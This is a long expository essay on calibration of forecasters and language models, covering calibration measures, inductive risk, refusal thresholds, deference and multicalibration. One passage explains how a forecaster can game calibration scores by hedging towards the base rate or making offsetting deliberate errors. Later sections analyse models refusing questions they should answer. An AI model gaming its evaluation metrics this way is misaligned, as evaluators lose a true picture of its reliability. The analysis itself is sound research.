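The long-run argument concerns coherent forecasters, whose probabilities obey the laws of probability. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that such a forecaster expects to be well calibrated. The basic idea is that someone who gives each of 1,000 claims an 80% chance must expect 800 of them to be true. If the claims are also roughly independent, that person must be nearly certain that the share will be close to 80%. Two coherent forecasters could disagree about every claim and both expect to be calibrated, so aiming for calibration cannot help either one decide which probabilities to adopt.

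An outside evaluator can still check the record and find that one of them was wrong. Dawid's theorem also doesn't cover incoherent forecasters, and language models may well be incoherent. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, asked a 30-billion-parameter model two-step questions, then asked it only the second step and supplied the answer to the first. The second step cannot be harder than the whole question, but the model was less confident about it in 31% of cases. Matta and colleagues measured confidence by how often repeated answers agreed, so the apparent incoherence may come from that measure rather than from the model's beliefs.

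In the short run, forecasters can improve their expected calibration score by hiding what they know. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 90% on Monday and 10% on Tuesday, independently. If the forecaster reports 0.9 and 0.1, each forecast is compared with a single day's outcome, and the expected gap is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If the forecaster reports 0.5 for both days, there is an 82% chance that it rains on exactly one of them, which makes the calibration error zero. Otherwise the error is 0.5, so the expected error is only 0.09.

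Hedging towards the combined frequency for the two days thus halves the expected calibration error, even though it discards everything the forecaster knows about each day. The expected Brier score gets worse, as it should, rising from 0.09 to 0.25. More data reduces hedging's advantage in calibration error but doesn't remove it. With 50 days of each kind, the expected calibration error is about 0.033 for honest forecasts and 0.024 for hedged ones.

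Later research has found other ways to game these measures. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) notes that a forecaster making sequential predictions can lower expected calibration error by basing them on past outcomes. According to *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025), forecasters can also make deliberate mistakes to cancel out earlier errors. Scoring a random selection of the forecasts removes the incentive to do this, but not every incentive to hedge.

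*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that evaluators can avoid this problem when they score a whole batch of predictions at once, as most language-model benchmarks do. It constructs calibration measures on which forecasting the true probabilities always gives the lowest expected error. But a constant forecast at the base rate would still do well on these measures once the batch is large.

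### Does calibration have value of its own?

Accuracy-first epistemology is the view that degrees of belief, or *credences*, are good only insofar as they are close to the truth. Its supporters argue from this that rational credences must obey the laws of probability, but the argument works only for some measures of closeness. Suppose someone is about to draw a ball from an urn that holds one red, one green and one white ball. Alice has a credence of 1/3 in each colour. Bob has a credence of 0 in each, which is incoherent because one of them must come out. Whichever ball is drawn, Bob's absolute errors add up to 1 and Alice's to 4/3, so Bob is closer to the truth by that measure. Alice is closer if the errors are squared, because her total is then 2/3 and Bob's is still 1.

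Richard Pettigrew tried to justify measures like the Brier score by making calibration part of accuracy. His axiom, Decomposition, replaces each credence with the share of truths among all propositions given that credence. Inaccuracy is then a weighted sum of the distance from the original credences to these corrected ones and the distance from the corrected ones to the truth. The timid forecaster's corrected credences match the truth exactly, so the whole Brier score of 0.16 comes from the first distance. For the constant and bold forecasters, the whole score comes from the second distance.

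The first of Levinstein's three objections in *Accuracy Uncomposed* (2017) is that calibration often seems irrelevant to how good a set of credences is. Suppose someone gives a credence of 0.7 to every proposition in two equally large sets, one about the weather in Bristol, of which 90% are true, and one about toadstool biology, of which 50% are true. The credences are perfectly calibrated overall but wrong about both subjects. In another of Levinstein's cases, someone has 1,000 slightly different credences, all close to 0.6, and 60% of the propositions are true. Each credence is alone in its group, so the fraction of true propositions in each group is either 0 or 1, and the average calibration gap is about 0.48. If an evaluator puts all 1,000 in one bin, the gap falls to about zero.

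Levinstein's second objection is that Decomposition makes the assessment of one belief depend on the truth of unrelated ones, although Pettigrew elsewhere treats a set of credences as just a list of separate attitudes. The third is that calibration cannot be a second source of value if only closeness to the truth matters. Calibration may still be a good sign, but supporters of accuracy-first epistemology have to derive that from accuracy instead of assuming it.

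Williams and Pettigrew (2023), in *Consequences of Calibration*, replied with a weaker requirement based on a remark by the philosopher Frank Ramsey. If someone has the same credence that each yellow toadstool is unwholesome, the best credence is the proportion that are. Their Calibration Test requires a measure of accuracy to rate that credence as best. If 7 out of 10 toadstools are unwholesome, the Brier score passes because its average is lowest at a credence of 0.7, while absolute error fails because its average is lowest at 1.

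They proved that a measure passes this test exactly when it is strictly proper, as long as it is continuous and adds up the scores of separate propositions. If *k* of *m* propositions are true and *f*(*q*) and *g*(*q*) are the scores for giving credence *q* to a truth and to a falsehood, the average score is

(*k*/*m*) *f*(*q*) + (1 − *k*/*m*) *g*(*q*).

This is also the expected score for one proposition with probability *k*/*m*. The same *q* is therefore best in both problems, and the result extends by continuity to irrational probabilities.

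Williams and Pettigrew's test avoids Levinstein's second and third objections, because an evaluator can check each credence separately against *k*/*m* and the test relies on only one kind of value. It also avoids an older objection from the philosopher James Joyce, who pointed out that credences of 0.5 in a claim and 0.5 in its negation are always calibrated, yet less accurate than 0.6 and 0.4 if the claim is true. The test does not favour 0.5 and 0.5 over 0.6 and 0.4, because it compares only sets of credences that assign the same number to every proposition.

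In the Bristol case, 0.7 is the best credence for someone who has to treat both subjects alike, but the test gives no reason to do so. Williams and Pettigrew extend the idea to people who sort propositions into several groups and give every proposition in a group the same credence. When each proposition has its own group, perfect calibration is the same as perfect accuracy.

On the most convincing account, calibration gives the best possible scores for cases that a model cannot or does not tell apart, but accuracy also depends on how well the model tells cases apart. The constant forecaster is right to choose 0.5 as its single score, but it fails because it gives that score to all 1,000 cases.

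### When rational forecasters look miscalibrated

A calibration test can also make good forecasters look bad. In *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, Dorst asks when poor calibration is evidence of irrational overconfidence. Suppose an urn holds 60 double-headed coins and 40 double-tailed ones, and someone draws one coin and tosses it ten times. Before the first toss, the rational credence in heads is 60% for each toss, but either all or none of them will land heads. A forecaster with that credence is certain to be miscalibrated because the outcomes are not independent. The same could happen to a model if many questions in a test depend on one fact.

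The choice of questions creates a more common problem. Dorst simulated a forecaster who knew the exact bias of every coin and always guessed the likelier side. Over all the tests, this forecaster was perfectly calibrated. But in tests where only 60% of the guesses were right, average confidence was 72.7%, and in tests where 90% were right, it was 77%. A low hit rate comes partly from harder coins and partly from bad luck, and the forecaster can lower its confidence for harder coins but can't predict bad luck.

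Psychologists have long treated overconfidence on hard tests and underconfidence on easy ones as evidence of bias. To see how much of this a rational person might show, Dorst asked about 200 Americans which of two large cities had more people. On the harder questions they were 75% confident and 45% correct, and on the easier ones 85% confident and 92% correct. Their calibration was worse than that of a simulated perfect reasoner with the same hit rates, but the gap was smaller than a comparison with perfect calibration would suggest.

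This matters for benchmarks that keep only questions earlier models got wrong. Matta and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a test includes only a model's wrong answers and any confidence above zero counts as overconfidence. Selecting questions this way can therefore exaggerate how miscalibrated a model is in ordinary use. But someone who asks mostly hard questions will still get misleading confidence, whether or not that confidence was reasonable given the model's training.

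### Proposals from 2026

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every benchmark result to come with a calibration score. Leaderboards would add a column for it, and reviewers would treat its absence as a flaw in the method. This would fix the lack of reporting they found, but the choice of score matters because, as they acknowledge, a model that always reports the same confidence can have an expected calibration error close to zero. They consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration. The results of Alves and Vermeersch suggest that AUROC is more useful for automation, since ranking by calibration error would have put the stated confidence ahead of the probe.

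Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, propose a measure of usefulness instead. They imagine a model that gets half its answers right and compare ways of estimating its confidence. An oracle that gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one has a calibration error of zero, as does an estimator that always gives the base rate of 0.5. A second oracle, which gives 0.75 to correct answers and 0.25 to wrong ones, has an error of 0.25, even though it also separates them perfectly.

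The EURO measure scores a confidence estimator for a user who needs a given level of confidence before trusting an answer. The estimator gets credit when its confidence leads the user to trust a correct answer or reject a wrong one, weighted by how much each outcome matters to that user. This total is then divided by a perfect oracle's total. If the user needs more than 50% confidence, the cautious oracle scores 1. If the user needs more than 90%, the cautious oracle's confidence is never high enough for the user to trust an answer, and it scores 0.9. Averaged over all confidence thresholds, the perfect oracle scores 1 and the base-rate estimator scores 0.75.

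In this example the average equals one minus the Brier score, so the two measures rank estimators the same way. They can differ when the model is right more or less than half the time. EURO's main advantage is that it also gives results for particular thresholds, which show whether an estimator is useful for a given level of risk.

The ACUTE protocol trains a small classifier on a model's internal activity, much like the probe above. Subramani and colleagues tested it on six models. When the task was to call software tools, standard recalibration of the models' own probabilities gave a calibration error of 0.02 and an average EURO of 0.78. A version of ACUTE had a higher calibration error, 0.07, but also a higher EURO, 0.87. The recalibrated scores had moved close to the base rate, so they were less useful for choosing which calls to trust. When the task was to summarize scientific papers,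 both approaches had a EURO of 0.77 to 0.78.

### What a good average can hide

Evaluators still need to take care when they use measures of accuracy and ranking to compare groups. The checker that flags wrong answers gave calibrated scores of 0.8 and 0.2 in Swahili, and 0.8 and 0.05 in English. It looks much worse in Swahili, where its Brier score is 0.16, than in English, where it is 0.07. But its resolution is 0.09 in both languages. The whole gap comes from the uncertainty term, because half of the Swahili answers are wrong, compared with only a fifth of the English ones.

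An overall average can also hide a real difference. Suppose nine in ten questions are in English and the rest are in Swahili. One model gets 10% of answers wrong in each language and always states 90% confidence. Another gets 5% wrong in English, where it states 95% confidence, and 55% wrong in Swahili, where it states 45%.

Both models are right 90% of the time, and both are perfectly calibrated in each language. The second has a better Brier score (0.07 against 0.09) and a better AUROC (0.75 against 0.5), because its confidence is lower in the language where it makes more mistakes. An evaluator who used only these overall figures would choose the second model, even though it gives Swahili speakers more wrong answers than right ones.

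## Acting on a model's probabilities: the costs of error and when to defer

How to act on a probability depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose a calibrated checker gives an answer a probability *p* of being wrong. If the developer flags the answer, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × c_FP, where c_FP is the cost of a false alarm. If the developer lets it through, the expected cost is *p* × c_FN, where c_FN is the cost of a miss. Flagging is cheaper when

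*p* × c_FN > (1 − *p*) × c_FP, which rearranges to *p* > c_FP/(c_FP + c_FN).

If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed error does 9, the developer should flag any answer whose probability of being wrong is above 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. This means flagging many answers that are probably correct.

*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) derives the same rule for donated kidneys, where a model estimates the probability that an organ should stay in the standard order of patients. If wrongly taking a kidney out of that order is β times as bad as wrongly leaving it in, the kidney should stay when the probability is at least 1/(1 + β). Over the study's range of β, from 0.1 to 9, the threshold falls from 0.91 to 0.1. It is 0.5 when the two mistakes are equally bad. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) points out that anyone who judges a classifier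 by its accuracy assumes both kinds of mistake are equally bad. In criminal sentencing, that would mean treating wrongful imprisonment as no worse than wrongful release.

The rule often conflicts with error-rate balance. The checker's calibrated scores were 0.8 and 0.2 in Swahili, and 0.8 and 0.05 in English. With a threshold of 0.1, the developer flags every Swahili answer but only the English answers that score 0.8, so the false positive rates are 100% and 5%. If a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 9, flagging every Swahili answer gives a loss of 500 per 1,000 answers. Flagging only the high scores would give a loss of 1,000, from 100 false alarms and 100 misses. In English, flagging every answer would raise the loss from 400 to 800 per 1,000 answers.

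### Rudner and Jeffrey on who should weigh the costs

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot leave it to other people to judge how harmful a mistake would be. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject it, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

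Suppose a batch of ball bearings for roller skates and a batch of polio vaccine each have a 1% chance of being defective, and throwing away a good batch costs 1. If shipping bad bearings costs 20, the manufacturer should reject the batch only when the risk is above 1/21, or about 5%, so it should ship the bearings. If shipping bad vaccine costs 10,000, the limit is about 0.01%, so the manufacturer should reject the vaccine at the same 1% risk.

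Jeffrey (1956) agreed in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgment, but concluded that scientists should neither accept nor reject hypotheses. The claim that a vaccine is free of live virus does not specify who will receive it. A physician may want it for children and a veterinarian for monkeys. If the risk of live virus is 1%, the physician should refuse the vaccine, while the veterinarian, who might tolerate 5%, should use it. A single verdict would be wrong for one of them. Applying the strictest standard to everyone would deny the veterinarian a vaccine worth using.

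Jeffrey proposed that the scientist report the probability and let each user decide, or else make a separate decision for each use. He admitted that this looks little like real science, since physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations without giving a probability that they are true. His proposal also requires a satisfactory theory of how evidence supports probabilities, which he did not think anyone had.

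Rudner had anticipated the proposal, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 1% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 1%. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his view.

### Douglas on values in the data

Douglas argues in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that the consequences of error matter long before anyone reports a probability. Her main example is a 1978 study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical. Researchers examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about the cancer rates. Counting too many doubtful slides as cancer may cause needless regulation, while counting too few may leave people exposed. An industry-sponsored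 re-examination found lower rates, and its supporters used it to weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

Douglas also revives Rudner's reply to Jeffrey. Scientists could report how uncertain each judgment is, but they would still have to make a value judgment about whether their estimate of the uncertainty was good enough. Sometimes there is no good estimate to report. For example, epidemiologists rely on death certificates, but nobody knows precisely how often these are wrong about rare cancers.

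The point about data applies to calibration too, because a developer cannot measure it without first deciding which answers count as wrong. Suppose a checker gives each of 100 answers a 0.8 probability of being wrong, and 70 are clearly wrong, 10 are clearly right and 20 are debatable. If the developer counts the debatable answers as wrong, 90% of the answers are wrong and the checker looks underconfident. If the developer counts them as right, only 70% are wrong and the checker looks overconfident. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) makes a related argument about what researchers conclude from benchmarks. If they wrongly conclude that models can predict people's life outcomes, governments may waste money on prediction tools, but if they wrongly conclude that models cannot, governments may miss chances to make policy more effective.

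Douglas is right that a reported probability cannot be entirely free of values, but it doesn't follow that the person reporting it should adjust it to reflect how harmful an error would be. Suppose a scientist believes there is a 5% chance that a vaccine is contaminated, but reports 20% because contamination would be so harmful. If a physician has already allowed for that harm by setting a 10% threshold for rejecting the vaccine, the harm is counted twice and the physician rejects a vaccine they should have used.

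Douglas's own position does not require this kind of adjustment. She holds that values may affect how much evidence a claim needs but never replace evidence. A developer can respect both arguments by publishing the rules for labelling debatable answers and reporting calibrated probabilities under those rules.

### One forecast for users with different costs

Calibration is useful under Jeffrey's division of labour because the person who publishes a score often doesn't know the costs of error for everyone who will use it. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* states the guarantee that people who act on calibrated forecasts do at least as well as they would by acting on the base rate, whatever their costs. If 10% of the cases that score 0.1 are positive, treating 0.1 as the true probability leads to the best single action for all of those cases, and acting on the base rate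 can at most match it.

Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) prove in *U-Calibration* that a good Brier score does not provide the same guarantee. Suppose the bold forecaster from the earlier comparison, which gave calibrated scores of 0.9 and 0.1 to 500 cases each, rounded those scores to 1 and 0. Its Brier score would be 0.10, still much better than the 0.25 of a constant forecast of 0.5. But a user for whom a miss costs 19 times as much as a false alarm has a threshold of 0.05 for flagging a case. Using the rounded scores, this user would miss 50 positive cases and raise 50 false alarms, which together cost as much as 1,000 false alarms. Using the constant forecast, the user would flag everything and raise only 500 false alarms.

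Calibration is sufficient for this guarantee but not necessary. The timid forecaster was badly calibrated, but a user with a threshold between its two scores, 0.4 and 0.6, would still make perfect decisions with it. Users with thresholds below 0.4 would flag everything and those with thresholds above 0.6 would flag nothing, just as they would with the base rate, so no user is worse off with the forecaster than with the base rate.

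Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues therefore propose *U-calibration*, which measures the most a forecaster can underperform the base rate under any bounded proper scoring rule. A low value guarantees that no user loses much by following the forecasts instead of the base rate. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (2026) calls predictions trustworthy when any decision-maker should be willing to use them over simpler alternatives such as a fixed base rate. This is a sensible but low minimum, since a forecaster who always reports the base rate also meets it.

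### Systems that have to answer, refuse or block

Some systems have to act on a probability rather than just report it. A chatbot has to answer or refuse, and a content filter has to remove a message or leave it up. Whoever sets the threshold in such a system has decided how bad each mistake is, even if they never thought of it that way. Rudner's argument therefore fully applies. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) accordingly holds that a language model should sometimes answer a question when little is at stake and refuse the same question when an error could do serious harm.

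Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, work out when a model should answer. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *L* points, and refusing a question that has an answer loses *C* points. If the model's answer is right with probability *p*, it should answer when

*p* ≥ (*L* − *C*)/(1 + *L*).

With *L* = 9 and free refusals (*C* = 0), the model should answer only if it is at least 90% likely to be right, which matches the 0.1 threshold for the risk of error. If an unnecessary refusal costs 2 points, as in the main version of the benchmark, the required probability falls to 70%. The original rule gives the same result if each cost is measured as the difference between the mistake and the right choice. Refusing when the answer would have been right then costs 3 (the lost point plus the penalty), and answering wrongly costs 7 (9 instead of 2), so the model should refuse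 when the risk of error is above 3/10.

Lei and colleagues tested 20 models on 15,000 questions, half of which had no proper answer because they lacked information or rested on a false premise. To estimate how serious an error would be on each question, language models compared four questions at a time and chose the most and least serious. UtilityAUC takes these estimates into account and runs from 0 for the worst possible result to 1 for the best.

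| | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions refused | UtilityAUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61% | 80% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75% | 62% | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62% | 92% | 0.82 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 60% | 82% | 0.75 |
| MiMo V2.5, with extended reasoning | 74% | 58% | 0.69 |

GPT-5.6 Sol answered many more questions correctly than GPT-5 but was no more useful by this measure, because it also attempted more questions that it should have refused. Extended reasoning had a similar effect on MiMo V2.5 and lowered its score. The exact ranking deserves less weight than the general pattern. Half of the questions called for a refusal, which is probably far more than in ordinary use and favours cautious models. Another evaluator could also reasonably choose a penalty other than 2 points.

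The threshold for refusing also depends on whose harm is counted. Suppose a wrong answer does 99 units of harm, and refusing when the model would have answered correctly does 1 unit of harm to the operator and 10 to the user, who has to find help elsewhere. An operator who ignores the harm to the user will refuse whenever the risk of error is above 1/100. Including it raises the threshold to 11/110, or 10%.

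*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, recommends that operators not set such costs alone, and that they at least publish them with reasons so that others can object. It also sets fixed limits on the most severe harms instead of assigning them a cost, so an operator cannot justify a serious harm by pointing to the value of the requests that the system handled well. This departs from the threshold rule, which allows any harm if the benefit is large enough.

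### Deference as letting someone else decide

A user who sees a model's probability must decide whether to act on it. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) define deferring to an expert as preferring to use the expert's opinions instead of one's own to make any decision. They compare this to giving the expert power of attorney. The person who defers keeps their own goals and takes only the probabilities from the expert.

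The more traditional account, called Reflection, requires a person who learns that the expert's probability is 70% to adopt exactly 70%. This leads to a contradiction when experts doubt their own expertise. Suppose a forecaster is only 70% sure that she is the best-informed person available. Someone who assumes that she is, and then adopts all her opinions, would have to be both 100% and 70% sure that she is the best informed.

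Dorst and colleagues replace Reflection with a weaker principle, *Total Trust*. Under this principle, someone who learns that the expert's estimate of any quantity is at least *t* should also estimate that quantity to be at least *t*. They prove that Total Trust is equivalent to deferring in their sense. It is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than one's own under every strictly proper measure of accuracy.

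One of their examples, adapted to the checker, shows that a better Brier score doesn't guarantee lower costs for every user. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a checker scores every wrong answer 1 and every correct answer 0.4. Its Brier score is 0.128, better than the 0.16 of a constant forecast of 0.2. A user for whom a false alarm costs 3 and a miss costs 7 should flag any answer whose probability of being wrong is above 0.3. Using the checker's scores, this user would flag all 1,000 answers at a cost of 2,400, whereas with only the base rate, the user would flag none and lose 1,400.

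### An overconfident forecaster worth deferring to

Most experts deserve trust only on some subjects. *Local Trust*, an essay based on the work of Dorst and colleagues, describes a weather forecaster, Alice, who is overconfident but still worth deferring to about rain. The table applies the essay's proportions to 300 days.

| Alice's forecast | Days | Days with rain | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
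| 100% | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 75% | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| 25% | 120 | 30 | 25% |
| 0% | 60 | 0 | 0% |

It rains on 120 of the 300 days, or 40%. When Alice says 75%, the real chance is only 70%, so a user who knows her record should not adopt her number. But on the 120 days when she says *at least* 75%, it rains 90 times, or exactly 75%. On the 180 days when she says at most 25%, it rains 30 times, or 17%. Her forecasts therefore satisfy Total Trust for the question of rain, even though they are not calibrated.

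Alice's overconfidence matters only to users whose threshold is between 70% and 75%. Suppose an organizer cancels an outdoor event if the chance of rain is above 72%, because a needless cancellation means a loss of 72 and a rained-out event a loss of 28. An organizer who knows only the base rate never cancels, and loses 120 × 28 = 3,360 over the 300 days. One who follows Alice cancels on 120 days, 30 of them needlessly, and has 30 events rained out, for a loss of 3,000. Cancelling on the 75% days increases the loss, but cancelling on the days when she is certain of rain reduces it by more. An organizer who reads her 75% as 70% cancels on only 20 days and loses 2,800.

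This depends on how overconfident she is. If it rained on only 60 of the 100 days when she said 75%, the frequency of rain on days when she said at least 75% would fall to 67%. An organizer with a threshold of 70% would then do better to never cancel than to follow her forecasts as stated.

Dorst and colleagues expect that Total Trust on a single subject is enough to justify delegating every decision about it, but they have not proved this in general. Alice's case is easy to check directly for choices with two options, like whether to cancel an event. For example, if the threshold for cancelling is below a 40% chance of rain, an organizer who knows only the base rate always cancels, while Alice at least avoids cancelling on the 60 days when it never rains.

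### When miscalibrated advice improved people's judgment

People also learn from the probabilities they see, and the best advice for a decision may not be the best for learning. In a preregistered experiment from November 2026, reported in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells in photographs were blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They judged 100 images, learning the right answer after each one, and then another 100, seeing an AI's prediction after each one. Finally, they judged new images without AI or feedback, with a better chance of a bonus if their Brier score was good.

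All three groups of 100 people saw predictions from the same image classifier, which was about 94% accurate. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate model. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, which were usually close to 0 or 1. The last saw only the labels "blast" or "non-blast".

Only the group that saw the cautious, miscalibrated probabilities became better calibrated. Its calibration error, measured by the reliability term of the Brier score, fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups' errors stayed at about 0.06. Accuracy rose by about three or four percentage points in all groups, with no clear difference between them.

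The participants were at first much too certain, giving almost half of the images a probability of at most 10% or at least 90%. They seem to have learned from the cautious display to be less extreme in general, but not which cells were hard to classify. The well-calibrated display did not show them caution, because extreme probabilities are usually justified for a model that is right 94% of the time.

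The result does not show that people should rely on miscalibrated probabilities, because participants took the final test without the AI. It also comes from one task in one session, so the improvement may not last or carry over to other tasks. The researchers say that developers should keep the model's calibrated probabilities available and disclose any version they adjust for teaching.

### How much calibration warranted reliance requires

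Calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for a user to be better off relying on a model. Alice is miscalibrated, yet most people would do better following her forecasts than a calibrated forecast of 40% every day. A particular user benefits from a model when acting on its scores leads to better decisions than the available alternative. The checker that scores answers 1 and 0.4 is ideal for someone with a threshold of 0.5 and harmful to someone with a threshold of 0.3.

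The case for requiring calibration is strongest when a developer publishes scores for people who will take them at face value, without knowing how harmful each kind of error would be to them. Calibration then protects all of them from doing worse than if they had acted on the base rate alone. If users can see a reliable record of how often cases with each score turn out positive, they can correct the scores themselves, and the model's ability to rank cases matters more.

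A system that acts on its own scores needs good calibration mainly near the thresholds it uses, but the people affected also need to know the error costs those thresholds are based on. In every case, users need evidence of how well the model has performed on decisions like theirs. Without it, they might still benefit from relying on the model, but they would have no good reason to do so.

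## Which groups, users and tasks should count

Before collecting evidence about "decisions like theirs", someone has to settle which decisions are alike. Every person and every question belongs to many groups, and a model's record can differ from one group to the next. Lily Hu gives the example of a tool that scores people's risk of some outcome. A score of 8 should correspond to a risk of 80%. The table covers only people with that score, in eight equally large groups, and shows the share of each group who go on to have the outcome.

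| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

Emily is a white woman aged 20 who scored 8. Among people with that score, the outcome occurs in 80% of white people, 80% of 20-year-olds, 67.5% of women, 65% of white women and 70% of white women aged 20. All five figures are correct, but they cannot all be Emily's risk. The probability of a single case depends on which group's frequencies one uses, which the philosopher Hans Reichenbach called the *reference class problem*.

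Even the narrowest group with reliable statistics, which here gives 70%, doesn't settle Emily's probability. Her job, address and medical history could each raise or lower the figure, just as earlier facts lowered it from 80% to 65% and then raised it to 70%. The narrowest group of all contains only Emily, and nobody has statistics on her outcome before it happens. The philosopher Alan Hájek, on whom Hu relies, argues that this problem affects every major interpretation of probability, and he doubts that any general rule will solve it.

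### Why calibration does not fix what one score means

The tool in the example is calibrated by race, by age, and by race and age together, since the two figures in every row average 80%. Someone who thinks calibration makes a score mean the same thing for everyone would therefore say that Emily's 8 means 80%. Hu objects that this follows only if race or age is the right reference class for Emily and everyone else with a score. If it were, learning a person's sex should never change the estimate of their risk, which is plainly false here.

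Requiring calibration in more groups helps, but only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every group. This is because a group can have a single member. The share of positive cases in that group is either 0 or 1, and a calibrated score must equal that share, so it must match the person's actual outcome. The same is true for each person, so every score must be correct. The requirement is still nearly as strict with a small tolerance. Stewart (2022), in *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment*, proves that if scores are within five percentage points of the true frequency in every group, then every positive case scores at least 0.95 and every negative case at most 0.05.

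Groups of one are artificial, but the same thing happens in larger groups. The checker gave 500 Swahili answers a score of 0.8, and 100 of them were correct. In the group of those 100 answers, the error rate at a score of 0.8 is zero.

Hu also rejects a more modest defense of calibration, that calibrating by race at least protects people from unfairness *because of* their race. If Emily's score is too high, the statistics don't show whether this is because she is a woman, because she is a young white woman, or for some other reason. To find out, we would need to know how the tool produces its scores.

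The objection also applies to error rates. In ProPublica's data, 45% of black defendants who were not arrested again had received a medium or high score. The rate could be far from 45% among those who were 50 years old with no previous convictions. Stewart points out that error rates in the same data differed between women and men, so an evaluator who looks only at race will miss a second disparity.

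A tool cannot equalize error rates across every possible grouping unless it classifies everyone correctly, classifies everyone incorrectly, flags everyone or flags no one. The possible groupings include groups of one person. If that person is a negative case, the group's false positive rate is either 0% or 100%, so equal rates require the tool to flag every negative case or none of them. The same is true of positive cases and the false negative rate.

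Hu is right that a group's calibration doesn't establish what one person's score means. But group calibration still has some value, as Hu acknowledges. It is useful for a judge to know that women with a score of 8 have a 67.5% risk, even though this doesn't settle what Emily's risk is.

### Gaps at the intersections

Stewart shows how an evaluator who cannot check every group can go wrong by checking the obvious ones separately, say by race and then by sex. In one of his examples, six people have a score of 2/3, and the table shows how many are positive cases.

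| | Black | White | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 3 |
| Women | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Total | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 4 of 6 |

The score is perfectly calibrated for men, women, black people and white people as whole groups, but it is too low for black women and white men and too high for black men and white women.

Error rates can hide the same pattern, as Stewart's second example shows when applied to the checker. Suppose the checker judges English arithmetic and Swahili translations perfectly, but gives a score of 0.5 to every English translation and every Swahili arithmetic answer. If the four sets are equally large and half the answers in each are wrong, the average error is 0.25 for both languages and for both tasks. A developer who tested languages and tasks separately would find no gap, even though someone using the checker for Swahili arithmetic would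 get no information from it.

Stewart connects this to a lawsuit that the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw used when she introduced intersectionality. General Motors hired no black women before 1964, and when it later laid off workers by seniority, every black woman it had hired after 1970 lost her job. Five black women sued. The court held that they could sue over race or sex "but not a combination of both", and it found no sex discrimination because the company had hired women before 1964, though those women were white.

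It helps to check combinations of language, task and user type first, because a score that is calibrated in every combination is also calibrated in the larger groups they form. The same holds for equal error rates. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten languages, ten kinds of task and five kinds of user make 500 combinations, so 10,000 labelled answers would leave an average of 20 for each. If the true error rate in one combination is 80%, an estimate from 20 answers will typically be off by about nine percentage points.

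### Multicalibration

Computer scientists have a technical answer that lies between checking a few groups and checking them all. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, call a predictor *multicalibrated* for a collection of groups if it is approximately calibrated in every group in the collection. If the tolerance is α, then among the members of any group *S* who receive score *v*,

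|*v* − share of positive cases| ≤ α,

with an exception for scores that very few members receive. The groups may overlap, and there may be a great many of them, such as every group that a combination of four recorded attributes can define.

Their motivating example is a lender that gives everyone in a poor community the same low chance of repaying. The score is calibrated for the community, but it hurts the members who would repay. Multicalibration protects those members if the lender's data can be used to identify them. It does not protect the groups in the proof above, such as the people the tool gets wrong, because nobody can identify them until the outcomes are known. This limit is sensible because an auditor who finds a group that did better than its scores predicted needs to know whether the developer overlooked something or the members were just lucky.

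The method for achieving it is simple in outline:

1. Start with any predictor.
2. Look for a group in the collection, and a score within it, where the score and the actual frequency differ by more than the tolerance.
3. Move that score to the actual frequency for those members only.
4. Check every group again, since groups overlap and a correction for one can upset another. Stop when no large gap remains.

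In Emily's case, suppose the collection contains the two races, two ages and two sexes, and the tolerance is three percentage points. The race and age groups pass. Women who scored 0.8 have a frequency of 0.675, so the procedure lowers their score to 0.675 and raises the men's to 0.925. On the next check, the white people who score 0.675 are all women, and their frequency is 0.65. That gap of 2.5 points is within the tolerance and no other gap is larger, so the procedure stops.

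Each correction lowers the Brier score by the squared gap times the share of cases it affects. Here the two corrections together reduce the score from 0.160 to 0.144. The score cannot fall below zero, so the procedure must eventually end. Because each correction lowers the score, protecting groups this way need not make predictions worse, unlike the methods for equalizing error rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a multicalibrated predictor can be nearly as accurate as the best predictor in any chosen set.

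The main cost is labelled data. In their procedure, the number of cases that is enough grows in proportion to

log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5),

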